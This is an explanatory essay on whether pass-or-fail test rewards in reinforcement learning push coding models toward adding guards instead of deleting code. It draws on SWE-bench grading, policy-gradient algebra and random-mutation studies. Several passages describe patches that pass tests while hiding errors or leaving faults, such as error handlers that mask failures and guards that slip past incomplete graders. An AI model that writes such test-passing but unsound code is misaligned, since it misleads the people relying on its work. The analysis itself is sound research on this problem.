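# Why test-based rewards make deleting code riskier than adding it

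## What the claim says and how tests grade a code change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write and repair a lot of software. Their developers train them for this work partly by trial and error. The model attempts a programming task, automated tests check the resulting code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the finished code passes its tests.

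Some people who work with coding models suspect that training on test results may teach them to repair programs by putting new code on top of old, even where a careful programmer would take something out. Working code usually comes with tests that it already passes. Adding a special case seldom makes one of those tests fail, while removing or restructuring code often does.

An additive edit adds code and leaves existing code in place. A subtractive edit removes existing code, alone or as part of restructuring. The break risk of an edit is the probability that it makes a previously passing test fail. The claim is that subtractive edits have a higher break risk than additive ones, and that models trained on outcome rewards come to avoid them for that reason.

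### Tests and coverage

A unit test is a short program that checks one small piece of a larger program. It calls a function with a fixed input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. If the two differ, the test fails. A test suite is a project's collection of tests, and programmers run it after a change to see whether they have broken anything.

Coverage measures how much of the program the test suite exercises, usually as the share of lines that run during at least one test. If a line never runs during testing, a programmer can usually delete it and every test will still pass. Even if a test runs the line, it may check only an unrelated part of the result. Break risk therefore depends on the suite as much as on the edit. A deletion that is certain to fail a test in a well-tested project can pass every test in a poorly tested one.

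### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in October 2023, grades changes to whole software projects. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a contributor offers to a project. Each pull request addressed a reported problem (an "issue") and changed at least one test file. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The human change from the original pull request, called the developer patch, serves as a reference.

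That reference also determines which tests count. A fail-to-pass test fails before the change and must pass after it, as evidence that the repair worked. A pass-to-pass test passes before the change and must still pass after it. SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the documentation of the grading code, lists this second requirement under "Maintenance" and counts a task as resolved only if every test of both kinds passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a half-finished repair, a repair that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch count equally as failures.

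Under the grading code's default setting, a pass-to-pass test that is missing from the results counts as failed. In Python, deleting a function that a test file imports by name typically stops the whole file from loading, so one careless removal can make many tests fail at once. However, the grader leaves a test out of the score if it passed before the developer patch and fails after it. A model that makes the same removal as the developer is therefore not penalized for breaking the tests that the developer also broke.

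*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request modified, not the project's whole suite. The same holds for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 developers. Deleting code that only the other test files exercise therefore has no effect on the grade.

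Wang and co-authors measured how often this grading misses broken behavior. They took 877 plausible patches (those that pass every grading test, whether or not they are correct) from three repair tools on SWE-bench Verified and ran every test file in each project. Sixty-eight of them, or 7.8%, failed a test that the developer patch passes. One patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data; it passed the graded files but broke a decoding test in another file. The count mixes additive and subtractive edits, so it shows that the grader understates the risk of breakage in general, but not whether it does so more for deletions.

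*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark covering several programming languages, takes its tests from runs of the full suite, so a deletion that would pass SWE-bench may well fail there.

SWE-bench Verified can measure little further progress. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports a top score of 97.00% on 1 September 2026 and notes that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February. This style of grading still matters because developers also use it to train models.

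### Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward

Reinforcement learning changes a model according to how well its own attempts turn out. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version for coding agents, which are models that open files, edit them and run commands over many steps. The agent makes several separate attempts at one task. After each attempt, a checking program written for that task runs on the code and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, with no score for the steps along the way. Training compares each attempt with the average of its group, then makes the text of the better attempts more likely and that of the worse ones less likely. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the general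 method was like "sucking supervision through a straw", because it applies a single number to a long stretch of work. Training reinforces a needless line in a passing attempt as much as the line that fixed the fault. Karpathy also called training on automatically checkable rewards the major new stage in building language models that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### An invented example: cleaning a path

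In this invented example, a program handles file paths such as `/home/ann/`. One of its functions tidies the paths, and two other functions call that function.

```python
def clean_path(path):
    path = path.strip()             # drop stray spaces
    path = path.removesuffix("/")   # drop a final slash
    return path

def join_path(folder, name):
    return clean_path(folder) + "/" + name

def same_folder(a, b):
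    return clean_path(a) == clean_path(b)
```

A user reports that `clean_path` turns the path `/`, which means the top folder of the disk, into an empty string. The fail-to-pass test checks that `clean_path("/")` returns `"/"`.

One patch adds a guard, which is a condition, early return or exception handler that diverts some inputs from existing code. Just before the line that drops the slash, it inserts "if the path is `/`, return it as it is". The other patch deletes the line that drops the slash. Because `join_path` and `same_folder` relied on that line, its author must also change both of them so that they drop the slash themselves. Either patch passes the new test. Suppose the suite already holds five other tests, all of which pass on the original code:

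| Existing test | Guard | Removal, callers unchanged | Removal, callers adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clean_path("/home/ann/")` gives `"/home/ann"` | passes | breaks | breaks |
| `clean_path(" /home/ann")` gives `"/home/ann"` | passes | passes | passes |
| `join_path("/home/ann/", "a.txt")` gives `"/home/ann/a.txt"` | passes | breaks | passes |
| `same_folder("/home/ann/", "/home/ann")` gives `True` | passes | breaks | passes |
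| `join_path("/", "etc")` gives `"/etc"` | breaks | breaks | passes |

The guard changes what `clean_path` returns for exactly one path, so only a test that involves that path can break. The removal changes the result for every path with a final slash, so it can break any test that uses one, whether the test calls `clean_path` directly or through another function. An author who forgets the callers breaks four tests out of five, and even one who remembers them breaks the first test, because it checks for the behaviour that the patch removes.

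But the guard also carries risk. In the last row, `join_path` had worked on the top folder only by accident, because the empty string plus a slash plus `etc` gives the right answer. Once the guard repairs `clean_path`, the result becomes `//etc`. If nobody wrote that test, the guard passes all the tests and the new fault stays in the program.

The result also depends on what the developer's patch did and which test files it touched. If the developer added a guard, the first test still passes and is on the pass-to-pass list, so any model patch that removes the line fails. If the developer removed the line, they would probably rewrite the first test to expect `"/home/ann/"` with its slash. It then becomes a fail-to-pass test, and a patch that adds a guard fails. If the tests for `same_folder` are in a file the pull request did not touch, SWE-bench does not run them, so they cannot catch a removal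 that does not account for `same_folder`. A grader that runs every test would fail that patch.

Wang and colleagues describe a real case much like the guard. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised a false error about imaginary coordinates. A repair tool added a condition that skipped the check when evaluation was off. The patch passed its tests, but it also let through points whose coordinates really are imaginary, which the developer patch still rejects. Break risk counts only failing tests, so an additive edit can do damage without raising it.

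### Three links in the claim, and who has stated them

The claim joins three statements, and any one of them could be false while the others hold.

The break-risk link is the claim that subtractive edits make passing tests fail more often than additive edits do. Random changes to tested code are enough to check it, without a language model. Its weak point is the choice of edits to compare. As the table shows, deleting code after looking up its callers differs from deleting it blindly, and the relevant edits are the ones a model in training would attempt.

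The training link is the claim that an outcome reward turns that difference in break risk into a preference for adding code over deleting it. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a model whose deletions keep failing could learn either to delete less or to find the callers before deleting, and the reward is the same either way. The difference also has no effect on tasks where all attempts pass or all fail.

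The explanation link is the claim that the models people use now write additively because of this preference. This is hard to establish because models may have picked up the habit earlier, from the enormous amount of human text and code they learn from before any reinforcement learning begins. Finding that a model avoids deletion therefore isn't enough to identify the cause.

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating the claim, but in a weaker form. It studies deletion avoidance, the tendency to keep code that the intended change requires removing. In the main form, called Guard-and-Go, a model keeps the code that the developer removed and routes execution around it. The paper hypothesizes that models avoid deletion because it is "insufficiently reinforced during code post-training", the stages that follow the initial learning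 from text. In its account, the habit of adding code may already be present in that text, and a tendency to act even when no action is needed may contribute to it. Tests then fail to correct the habit because they accept patches that leave the old code in place.

That is a claim about leniency towards additions, and it doesn't require deletions to fail more often. If tests merely don't penalize additions, reinforcement learning should leave a model about as additive as it was before. The model should become more additive as training goes on if the cause is instead the risk that deletions break tests.

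Karpathy's complaint is better known but covers less. Karpathy (2025) wrote on X on 9 October 2025 that he did not know what laboratories were doing to models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors a program raises. He asked for better rewards in such cases. He blamed reinforcement learning for unnecessary guards, which fits the claimed link to training, but he mentioned neither tests nor deletion and wrote the post half as a joke. In the interview with Patel he again called the models "way too over-defensive" and complained of code that intercepts errors he was content to let happen. There, however, he attributed their trouble with his project to "too much memory" of the typical ways of doing things on the Internet, and said they kept mistaking his unusual code for the ordinary kind.

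## How a pass-or-fail reward could turn break risk into a preference

If deletions break passing tests more often than additions do, this can lead a model to prefer additions only if the difference affects the reward and the reward changes how often the model chooses each kind of edit. A few lines of algebra can describe both steps and show where the argument can fail.

### The pass probability of an edit

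Let *f* be the probability that an edit fixes the reported fault and so passes every fail-to-pass test. Let *s* be the probability that an edit which does so also passes every pass-to-pass test. The edit's pass probability *p* is then

p = f × s

Both factors count because training commonly uses the same all-or-nothing rule as SWE-bench. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes that rule as standard, and *SWE-Master* (2026), a recipe for training coding agents, also uses it. If edits that miss the fault break other things as often as edits that fix it, *s* is one minus the break risk. In practice, edits that miss the fault probably break other things somewhat more often, since a model that has misunderstood the code is likely to make both mistakes.

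The following probabilities are invented and describe a guard and a removal like the ones in the path-cleaning example. The guard handles the case in the bug report but may miss a related case that the hidden test checks, so its *f* is 0.70. The removal eliminates the cause of the bug and has an *f* of 0.95, but it often breaks something unless its author has checked the callers.

| Edit | f | s | p |
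|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Removal, callers unchecked | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Removal, callers checked | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Checking the callers is enough to reverse the order. The two kinds of edit earn the same reward on average when

s_del / s_add = f_add / f_del

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, so the removal earns more reward on average once its *s* exceeds 0.71. At that point its break risk is 29%, compared with 4% for the guard. A deletion can be seven times as likely to break a test and still earn as much on average, provided it fixes the fault more reliably. A higher break risk is therefore not enough to show that the reward favors additions.

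Real agents lose a lot of reward through *s*. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for numerical computing, 44.1% to 65.4% of each agent's failed attempts broke at least one existing test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of successive requests on the same project and found that breaking earlier behavior was the most common kind of first failure for every model, at 37% to 55%. Neither figure separates additions from deletions.

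### From a gap in pass rates to a habit

Now treat the model as having only two options, to add or to delete, and let π be the probability that it adds. Training adjusts π through an underlying number called a logit, written θ, which can take any value:

π = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

The odds of adding, π/(1 − π), equal e^θ, so raising the logit by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model's average reward is

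J = π p_add + (1 − π) p_del

A policy gradient method moves θ in the direction that raises J. Because π changes with θ at the rate π(1 − π), the slope is

dJ/dθ = π(1 − π)(p_add − p_del)

For any number of options, the slope for an option's logit is the option's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*). With two options, this rule reduces to the line above.

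The factor π(1 − π) is always positive, so the direction of training depends only on which edit passes more often. Say the model makes eight attempts at one task, four with the guard and four with the unchecked removal. On average, 2.7 of the guard attempts and 1.7 of the removal attempts pass, for a group average of 0.55. The guards score 0.12 above that average and the removals 0.12 below it, so the update makes guards more likely. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the edit is a deletion, so the model would learn to avoid any kind of edit that failed this often.

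A model could still learn to prefer adding code, even though checked deletion earns more than either adding or unchecked deletion, if it rarely checks before deleting at the start. Suppose it begins by adding 60% of the time, deleting without checking 39% of the time and deleting after checking 1% of the time. Under Mei and colleagues' rule, the logit for adding rises about twenty times as fast as the logit for checked deletion, because the rule multiplies each option's advantage by how often the model already picks it. A group of eight attempts also has a 92% chance of containing no checked deletion, in which case the reward cannot reinforce it.

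Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, this kind of training eventually reaches the best option. But their bound on the training time grows as the probability of that option shrinks. A training run of ordinary length could therefore end with a model that mostly adds code, even though careful deletion would have earned more reward. How often the model deletes carefully at the start may matter as much as how much reward careful deletion earns.

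### How fast a small gap compounds

Under the ordinary gradient, the factor π(1 − π) makes the steps smaller as the model becomes more one-sided. The natural gradient removes that factor. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the natural gradient as the ordinary gradient corrected by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the choice probabilities respond to each parameter. For a single logit, the Fisher information is π(1 − π), and dividing by it leaves p_add − p_del. In *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), the same update multiplies each option's probability by e raised to the step size times the option's advantage, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

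With a step size of 1 and a constant gap of 0.1 in favor of adding, each update raises the logit by 0.1, which multiplies the odds of adding by 1.105. Thirty updates multiply the odds by e³, or about 20. A model that started out adding code half the time would then add it 95% of the time.

The speed depends heavily on the update rule, though. Thirty plain-gradient steps of the same size, from the same starting point, only double the odds and take the model from 50% to 67%. Language models also have no single logit for adding code, and a step size of 1 has no counterpart in their training. The calculation shows that a small steady gap can produce a lopsided preference, but not how many updates that would take. The gap is also unlikely to stay constant. If the model gets better at finding callers, *s* for its deletions rises, and the gap closes or changes sign.

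Many training recipes also use a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies a simplified model in which the penalty pulls the log-odds back in proportion to how far they have moved. With the natural gradient, the log-odds stop moving once they have shifted by the gap divided by the penalty's strength. For a gap of 0.1 and a strength of 0.1, the odds of adding rise 2.7-fold and then stop. At a strength of 0.01, they could rise about 22,000-fold, so the penalty barely limits the increase. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove more generally that at any fixed strength, a large enough difference in reward puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. Xu and colleagues trained their coding agents without a KL penalty.

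The two-option model also assumes that the probabilities of different additions rise and fall together, so that rewarding a guard in one project makes guards more likely in another. Huang and colleagues looked for this coupling in mathematics by computing how an update on one correct solution would change the probability of another. Solutions using the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions using different methods. "Add code" may be too broad a category to behave like a mathematical method. If it is, training could make a model more likely to add guards in some situations without giving it a general preference for adding code.

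### When deletion passes less often, equally often or more often

If additions pass more often than deletions, the tests in effect penalize deletion. The share of the model's edits that add code should then grow during training for as long as the difference in pass rates lasts.

If adding and deleting code pass equally often, the slope is zero, so a model that added 80% of the time before reinforcement learning still does so afterwards. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single step of a longer attempt likewise contributes nothing to the policy gradient if every available action is equally likely to lead to success.

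If deletions pass more often than additions, training makes the model delete more. This can happen even when deletions have the higher break risk, as in the bottom row of the table.

The finished model alone doesn't show whether training produced a habit or left an existing one unchanged. One model might add code 80% of the time because it did so before training and the tests did not select against additions. Another might have started at 50% and reached 80% after about 14 natural-gradient updates with a gap of 0.1, because the tests selected for additions.

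If a model's habit of adding code merely persists through training, a developer has to supply something that favors deletion, such as examples of it or an added test that fails if specified code is still present. If the reward selects for additions, the developer has to make deleting code no more likely to break tests than adding it, for instance by teaching the model to look up callers before it deletes.

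*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) suggests that training can favor one option over another even when both pass equally often. Suppose a model adds code 60% of the time, deletes it 20% of the time and makes poor edits the other 20%. Additions and deletions each pass with probability 0.6, and poor edits with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.52, so adding and deleting both beat it by 0.08. The plain policy gradient multiplies that advantage by each option's probability, giving 0.048 for adding and 0.016 for deleting, so adding becomes more likely relative to deleting.

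The effect weakens as the poor edits disappear. Sinha and colleagues describe it as independent of the optimization algorithm, but their theorem assumes the plain gradient. The effect does not occur under the natural gradient, where equal advantages multiply both probabilities by the same factor. Still, a rising share of additions during training does not prove that deletions fail more often. The share can also rise because additions were already common and some third kind of edit was failing.

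All these pass rates are averages over tasks, and the tasks don't contribute equally to training. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pass-or-fail reward carries the strongest signal when about half the attempts at a task succeed. In groups of eight attempts, 99% of groups contain both a success and a failure at a 50% pass rate, but only 34% do at a 95% pass rate. In Xu and colleagues' training run with the pass-or-fail reward, an average of 47.9% of groups had any difference in reward.

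Ebrahimi and colleagues report the only observed pass rates sorted by kind of edit. Among submissions to SWE-bench Verified, 85.2% of patches passed when they removed or replaced most of the code the developer removed, compared with 72.2% of Guard-and-Go patches. But the models chose their own approach to each task, and they may have deleted code where the right deletion was easy to see. The developer had also removed code in all of these tasks, so the tests suited patches that removed it. The figures come from finished models and mix *f* with *s*. They make it harder to assume that deletion is poorly rewarded, but they show little beyond that.

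A reward equal to the share of tests passed can be higher for a patch that does nothing than for one that fixes the fault. Suppose a task has one fail-to-pass test and 50 pass-to-pass tests. A patch that does nothing passes 50 of 51, or 98%, while a patch that fixes the fault but breaks three tests passes 48 of 51, or 94%. A pass-or-fail reward gives both 0. Xu and colleagues found that when the reward was the share of tests passed, the average penalty for breaking tests was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3% of the positive training signals went to patches that left that share unchanged. They describe the resulting bias as conservative, and performance soon collapsed. However, they did not sort the patches into additions and deletions, and a bias against changing anything would discourage many additions too.

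### Retreat within a single attempt

A coding agent usually runs tests before it submits. It may delete some code, see an old test fail, restore the code and add a guard instead. Its finished patches could therefore be mostly additive even if training hasn't changed what the agent tries first.

Suppose half of all attempts begin with a guard and half with an unchecked removal, which breaks something 55% of the time. Suppose too that the tests the agent runs reveal 80% of these breakages, and that the agent switches to a guard after half of the breakages it sees. Then 22% of the attempts that began with a removal end with a guard, which raises the share of guards among finished patches from 50% to 61%.

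The same behavior reduces the pressure against deleting first. An attempt that begins with a removal can still pass by switching to the guard, so its pass probability rises from 0.43 to 0.58, and its disadvantage against starting with the guard falls from 0.24 to 0.10. If the agent deletes, retreats and passes, the outcome reward reinforces both the abandoned deletion and the guard that replaced it. The model may learn from such attempts to retreat, rather than never to delete.

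The tests an agent can see may favor additions even when the final reward does not. In Xu and colleagues' setup, agents can run the project's existing tests, but the benchmark's additional tests stay hidden. Existing tests are good at catching breakage but usually reveal little about whether the reported fault is gone. In the table, the checked removal passes the existing tests 90% of the time and the guard 96%, so an agent judging by those tests alone would choose the guard, even though the removal passes the full grading more often. An agent can partly correct for this by writing its own test for the fault.

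Agents often edit and retest their code after a failure, which gives them a chance to retreat from a deletion. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) reports that two models did this after 77.1% and 77.7% of test runs with an explicit failure, rising to 86.0% and 87.1% after further training. Those rates don't show whether the next edit repaired the deletion or replaced it.

Evidence on what the revisions contain is indirect. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) traced each block of code in successful SWE-bench Verified patches to the step that wrote it, then removed the block to see whether the tests still passed. The steps that wrote the fix accounted for 83% of the unneeded code and later revisions for 11%. Blocks from revisions were unneeded only slightly more often, at 29% against 25%. Backing away from failed deletions therefore doesn't look like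 the main source of unneeded code. But a guard that replaces a failed deletion may well be necessary for the tests to pass, in which case it wouldn't count as unneeded, and a deletion that the agent fully reverses leaves no trace in the final patch.

Feedback does not reliably make agents more cautious, either. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) examined second attempts that fixed real Python bugs. When the agent had seen a transcript of its earlier failure, 11 of 71 fixes broke other tests, compared with 3 of 54 from plain retries. The numbers are small, and some of the broken tests only checked formatting or timing. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), test feedback helped models fix more bugs, but the share of their edits that were needed to fix the bug mostly stayed the same or fell.

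Agents can also avoid breaking tests by making no edit. *TDAD* (2026) gave an agent a map connecting code to the tests that might break. The failure rate among pass-to-pass tests fell from 6.08% to 1.82%, and the agent more often submitted nothing when the map indicated risk.

### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

Applying the model requires measuring *f* and *s* separately for additions and deletions. *TDAD* already reports the share of patches that break a pass-to-pass test separately from the share that fix the fault, but the patches would still have to be sorted by kind of edit. To avoid the problem with Ebrahimi and colleagues' pass rates, an experimenter would ask for an addition in some attempts at a task and a deletion in others, instead of letting the language model choose. The attempts should come from the language model in training, and the tasks on which attempts differ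 in reward should get the most weight.

Even a clear gap would show only the direction of the pressure. To see whether training responds to it, researchers would have to measure the share of additive edits on a fixed set of tasks before reinforcement learning and at intervals during it. They could then vary the gap, for example by dropping the pass-to-pass tests from the reward in one of two otherwise identical runs. If the share rises only in the run that keeps those tests, break risk is the likely cause. If it rises equally in both, the cause is something else, perhaps the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe.

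Measuring retreat requires the record of each attempt as well as the final patch. The record should show how often the agent tried a deletion, the test results, and whether the agent then repaired the deletion, replaced it or gave up. Of all these quantities, *s* for a careless edit is the easiest to estimate, because you only need to make random changes to a tested program and count the neutral variants, without using a language model.

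## Random additions and deletions scored by tests

For decades, researchers have made random changes to programs and used tests to decide which changes to keep. Some hoped to evolve useful programs, and others wanted to know how much they could change working software without breaking it. Because the edits are random, habit can't explain which ones are kept.

### Programs that grow without improving

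Genetic programming is a search method that starts with a population of random programs, scores each one on test cases, and lets the better scorers produce more offspring. A program is usually a tree, with each operation above its inputs. The main way to produce offspring is crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a copy of a random branch from another.

The programs in such a population tend to keep getting longer, even after their scores have stopped rising. Much of the extra code, such as a long sum that the program then multiplies by zero, has no effect on the answer. The score doesn't depend on length, and crossover without selection would add about as much code as it removes. The growth must therefore come from a difference in length between the offspring that score well and those that don't.

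Soule and Heckendorn (2002), in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, examined three hypotheses for that difference. One, the protection hypothesis, is that because most crossovers do harm, a program padded with useless code is a safer parent. A random cut is more likely to land in the padding and leave the working part intact.

Removal bias, which Terence Soule and James Foster proposed in 1998, is the tendency of offspring to keep their score more often when they lose a small branch than when they lose a large one. This happens because a small branch is more likely to consist entirely of useless code. The size of the branch that replaces it matters much less, because code inserted into a useless part of the program is usually useless too.

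William Langdon and colleagues, including Soule and Foster, set out a rival account, the drift hypothesis, in 1999. Many more long programs than short ones achieve any given score, so a search that keeps finding programs with the same score will mostly find longer ones, whatever crossover does to them.

A hypothetical example shows how removal bias produces growth. Suppose crossover removes one branch and inserts another, each equally likely to have 2 or 10 nodes. Offspring keep their parent's score 80% of the time after a small removal and 40% of the time after a large one, whatever the size of the insertion. Offspring that keep their score lost 4.7 nodes on average, because two-thirds of them lost the small branch, and gained 6. The population therefore grows by 1.3 nodes per generation, even though crossover itself removes and inserts branches of the same average size.

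Soule and Heckendorn found that, as removal bias predicts, crossover had a worse effect on the score when it removed a larger branch. The size of the added branch had a much weaker relationship with the score. They also found that random changes to single nodes made programs grow more, which supports protection, since padding helps a program more when it is damaged more often. They concluded that their results seem to refute drift. That conclusion is less secure than the other two, because evidence for removal bias does not rule out a second cause.

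Protection has no obvious counterpart in the training of coding models, because nobody randomly damages a model's patch after it is written. Removal bias is closer to the break-risk link. But crossover always cuts and inserts in the same step, so Soule and Heckendorn's result compares large cuts with small cuts and large insertions with small insertions, but not deleting with adding.

The usual remedy for program growth is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a penalty proportional to a program's length from its score. If two programs pass the same tests, the shorter one scores higher and has more offspring. A penalty that is too heavy favors very short programs that solve nothing.

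### Growth when passing is all that counts

In a later experiment, programs grew without crossover and with only a pass-or-fail score. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues started from a working sorting program of fewer than 200 lines of assembly code, the elementary instructions that a compiler produces. Each random edit copied an instruction to another place, deleted one or swapped two. They kept an edited program only if it passed all its tests, and repeated this for 250 rounds with a population of 100 programs.

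The average program grew. A copy adds one instruction and a deletion removes one, so if the experiment tried both equally often, copies must have survived more often than deletions. However, some of the growth may have occurred because extra instructions protect a program from later edits. The surviving programs also became better at tolerating random edits, and Schulte and colleagues suggest that useless instructions were one reason.

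In a second run, they also discarded any program longer than the original, which was enough to stop the growth. Program length occasionally dipped and then recovered. Tolerance of further edits still rose a little.

The sorting program was a side experiment. In the main one, Schulte and colleagues made single random edits to 22 programs, changing only code that the tests run, and measured how often the edited program still passed all its tests. An edited program that passes is called a neutral variant. On average, 33.9% of edits to C source code and 39.6% of edits to assembly code produced neutral variants. They did not report separate rates for copies, deletions and swaps, so these figures don't show which kind of edit software tolerates best.

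### Six Java projects

*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (Harrand, Allier and colleagues, 2019) separates the kinds of edit. The study used six widely used Java libraries, whose tests run between 70% and 96% of the statements. Its tool picked a random statement that at least one test runs. It then deleted the statement along with anything nested inside it, inserted another statement just before it, or replaced it with another statement. The tool copied the inserted statements from elsewhere in the same program, choosing ones that use compatible data types and renaming their variables to match the surrounding code.

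The tool generated 180,207 variants. Java's compiler, which checks a program before it can run, accepted 98,225 of them, and 23,445 of those were neutral. (The last two totals leave out one of the libraries, Commons Lang, apparently by mistake, but the percentages that follow include it.)

Among the variants that compiled, 51.8% of additions passed every test, compared with 22.5% of deletions and 15.4% of replacements. A random addition therefore had about a 48% chance of breaking something, and a random deletion about 78%. Additions passed 2.2 to 3.3 times as often as deletions in each of the six libraries, and the margin of error on the overall rates is less than one percentage point. Replacements passed least often, as expected, because each one deletes a statement and adds another.

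Among results from random edits, this is the clearest support for a link between deleting code and the risk of breaking it. The gap is also large enough to matter for an outcome reward. If these rates held for edits that repair a fault, a deletion would have to fix the fault 2.3 times as often as an addition to earn the same reward on average.

Nearly half of the additions that compiled still broke a test, many more than one would expect if each were a guard that affects a single input.

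### Why so many additions do no harm

How often additions survived depended heavily on the kind of statement added. More than 60% of added conditionals were neutral in JGit, a library for the version-control system Git, and so were more than 60% of added loops in Gson, which converts Java objects to and from a text format. Harrand and colleagues explain that in many of these cases the condition is never true where the copy lands, so the program evaluates the condition and skips the body.

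Added assignments also did well, for a different reason. Java programmers often create a variable a few lines before giving it its first real value, so the program overwrites any stray value inserted between the two. Added return statements did badly almost everywhere, because they end a function early and tests mostly check what a function returns.

Inserted try blocks, which run some code and catch any error it raises, passed the tests more than 60% of the time in JGit and Commons IO, though the tool inserted too few of them to give a rate for every library. An error inside the block need not reach the test, so code that fails immediately can look harmless. Harrand and colleagues used this in a later experiment, inserting calls to randomly chosen functions, each wrapped in a try block. Of the 259,099 variants that compiled, 66.3% passed the tests, compared with about 45% for inserted calls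 in the original experiment. The newer tool also chose its calls more carefully, so the wrapping may account for only part of the increase.

Tests are thus unlikely to fail because of a conditional that never applies or a handler that hides an error. Karpathy's complaint was about such handlers. But Harrand and colleagues' conditionals were copies that happened to do nothing, whereas a guard that fixes a bug has to act on at least one input.

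The deletions that passed the tests often removed code the program didn't need. One removed a check that replaced an empty padding string with a space, which was redundant because the next two functions called made the same check. Another removed a line that stored a result for reuse, so the program gave the same answers more slowly. Deletions of function calls passed more often than average, partly because some calls repeat earlier ones and others have no lasting effect. Deletions of loops rarely passed.

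### More tests, nearly the same result

Harrand and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between a statement's neutral rate and the number of tests that run it, although more tests might be expected to catch more edits. A straight-line fit had an adjusted R² of about 0.002, so the number of tests accounted for roughly 0.2% of the variation between statements. Where only one test ran the statement, 26.9% of compiling edits were neutral, compared with 23.9% overall.

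Their explanation is that some code is only loosely specified. For example, a hash function turns a piece of data into a number for quick lookup, and it can return almost any number as long as the same data always gives the same one. The tool deleted a line from such a function in Commons Collections, a library of data structures, and all 422 tests that run the line still passed. In Gson, it replaced the whole body of a function that converts data types with a line that returns the input unchanged. The function ran 6,000 times across 624 tests without a failure.

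An earlier analysis of the same edits, *Automatic Software Diversity in the Light of Test Suites* (Baudry, Allier and colleagues, 2015), attributes a larger role to the number of tests. It divided the statements in each library into lightly and heavily tested groups. The groups' pass rates differed significantly in four of the six libraries, and statements with more tests generally had fewer neutral variants. The decline was steepest among statements with few tests, where one more test is likely to check something new.

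The two analyses are compatible. The average can fall as the number of tests grows, even though that number barely helps predict what will happen at a particular statement. For example, hundreds of tests can run a frequently used helper function without checking what it does. Neither analysis separates additions from deletions, so neither shows whether more tests would widen the gap between the two. Both also leave out code that no test runs.

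An edit that passes the tests may be harmless, or the tests may have missed the damage. Mutation testing grades a test suite by deliberately damaging the program, for instance by deleting a statement, and counting how often the tests fail. Testers usually treat a passing edit as damage the tests missed. Schulte and colleagues object that many passing edits are other correct ways of writing the program. They examined by hand 35 neutral variants, meaning edited versions that still pass the tests, of a simple sorting program and found all 35 correct. In the Java libraries, Baudry and colleagues did find neutral variants with real bugs, mostly in code that only one test runs.

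### A study in which deletion came first

In *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin*, Petke, Alexander and colleagues (2023) seem to have found that deleting code is less risky than adding it. They made random edits to ten Java projects, concentrating on the functions that take up most of the running time. When they edited whole statements, the median pass rate across projects was 30.2% for deletions, 23.6% for swaps, 11.6% for copied-in statements and 9.6% for replacements. Deletion partly explains the result for swaps, because when the tool swaps a statement with a larger one that contains it, the rest of the larger statement disappears. This happened in about 13% of swaps.

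Petke and colleagues present this as agreement with Harrand and colleagues, whose abstract calls deletion "surprisingly effective". But the rates in the earlier paper are clearly higher for additions. Most of the disagreement probably arises because Harrand and colleagues left out programs that don't compile, while Petke and colleagues counted them as failures. A statement copied to a random place often refers to variables that don't exist there, and Petke and colleagues' tool did not rename them.

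An older experiment reports enough detail to calculate the rates both ways. Baudry, Allier and Monperrus (2014), in *Tailored Source Code Transformations to Synthesize Computationally Diverse Program Variants*, tried several kinds of edit on nine Java programs. These are the results for Commons Collections:

| Edit | Tried | Compiled | Passed all tests | Passed, as share of tried | Passed, as share of compiled |
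|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, any statement | 2,885 | 101 | 74 | 3% | 73% |
| Addition, matching types and renamed variables | 2,143 | 645 | 366 | 17% | 57% |
| Deletion | 1,661 | 973 | 174 | 10% | 18% |

Deletions passed the tests much more often than crude additions across all attempts, but much less often among programs that compiled. More careful additions passed more often than deletions by both measures. Among programs that compiled, both kinds of addition passed more often than deletions in all nine projects, though the careful additions led by less than three percentage points in two of the smaller ones.

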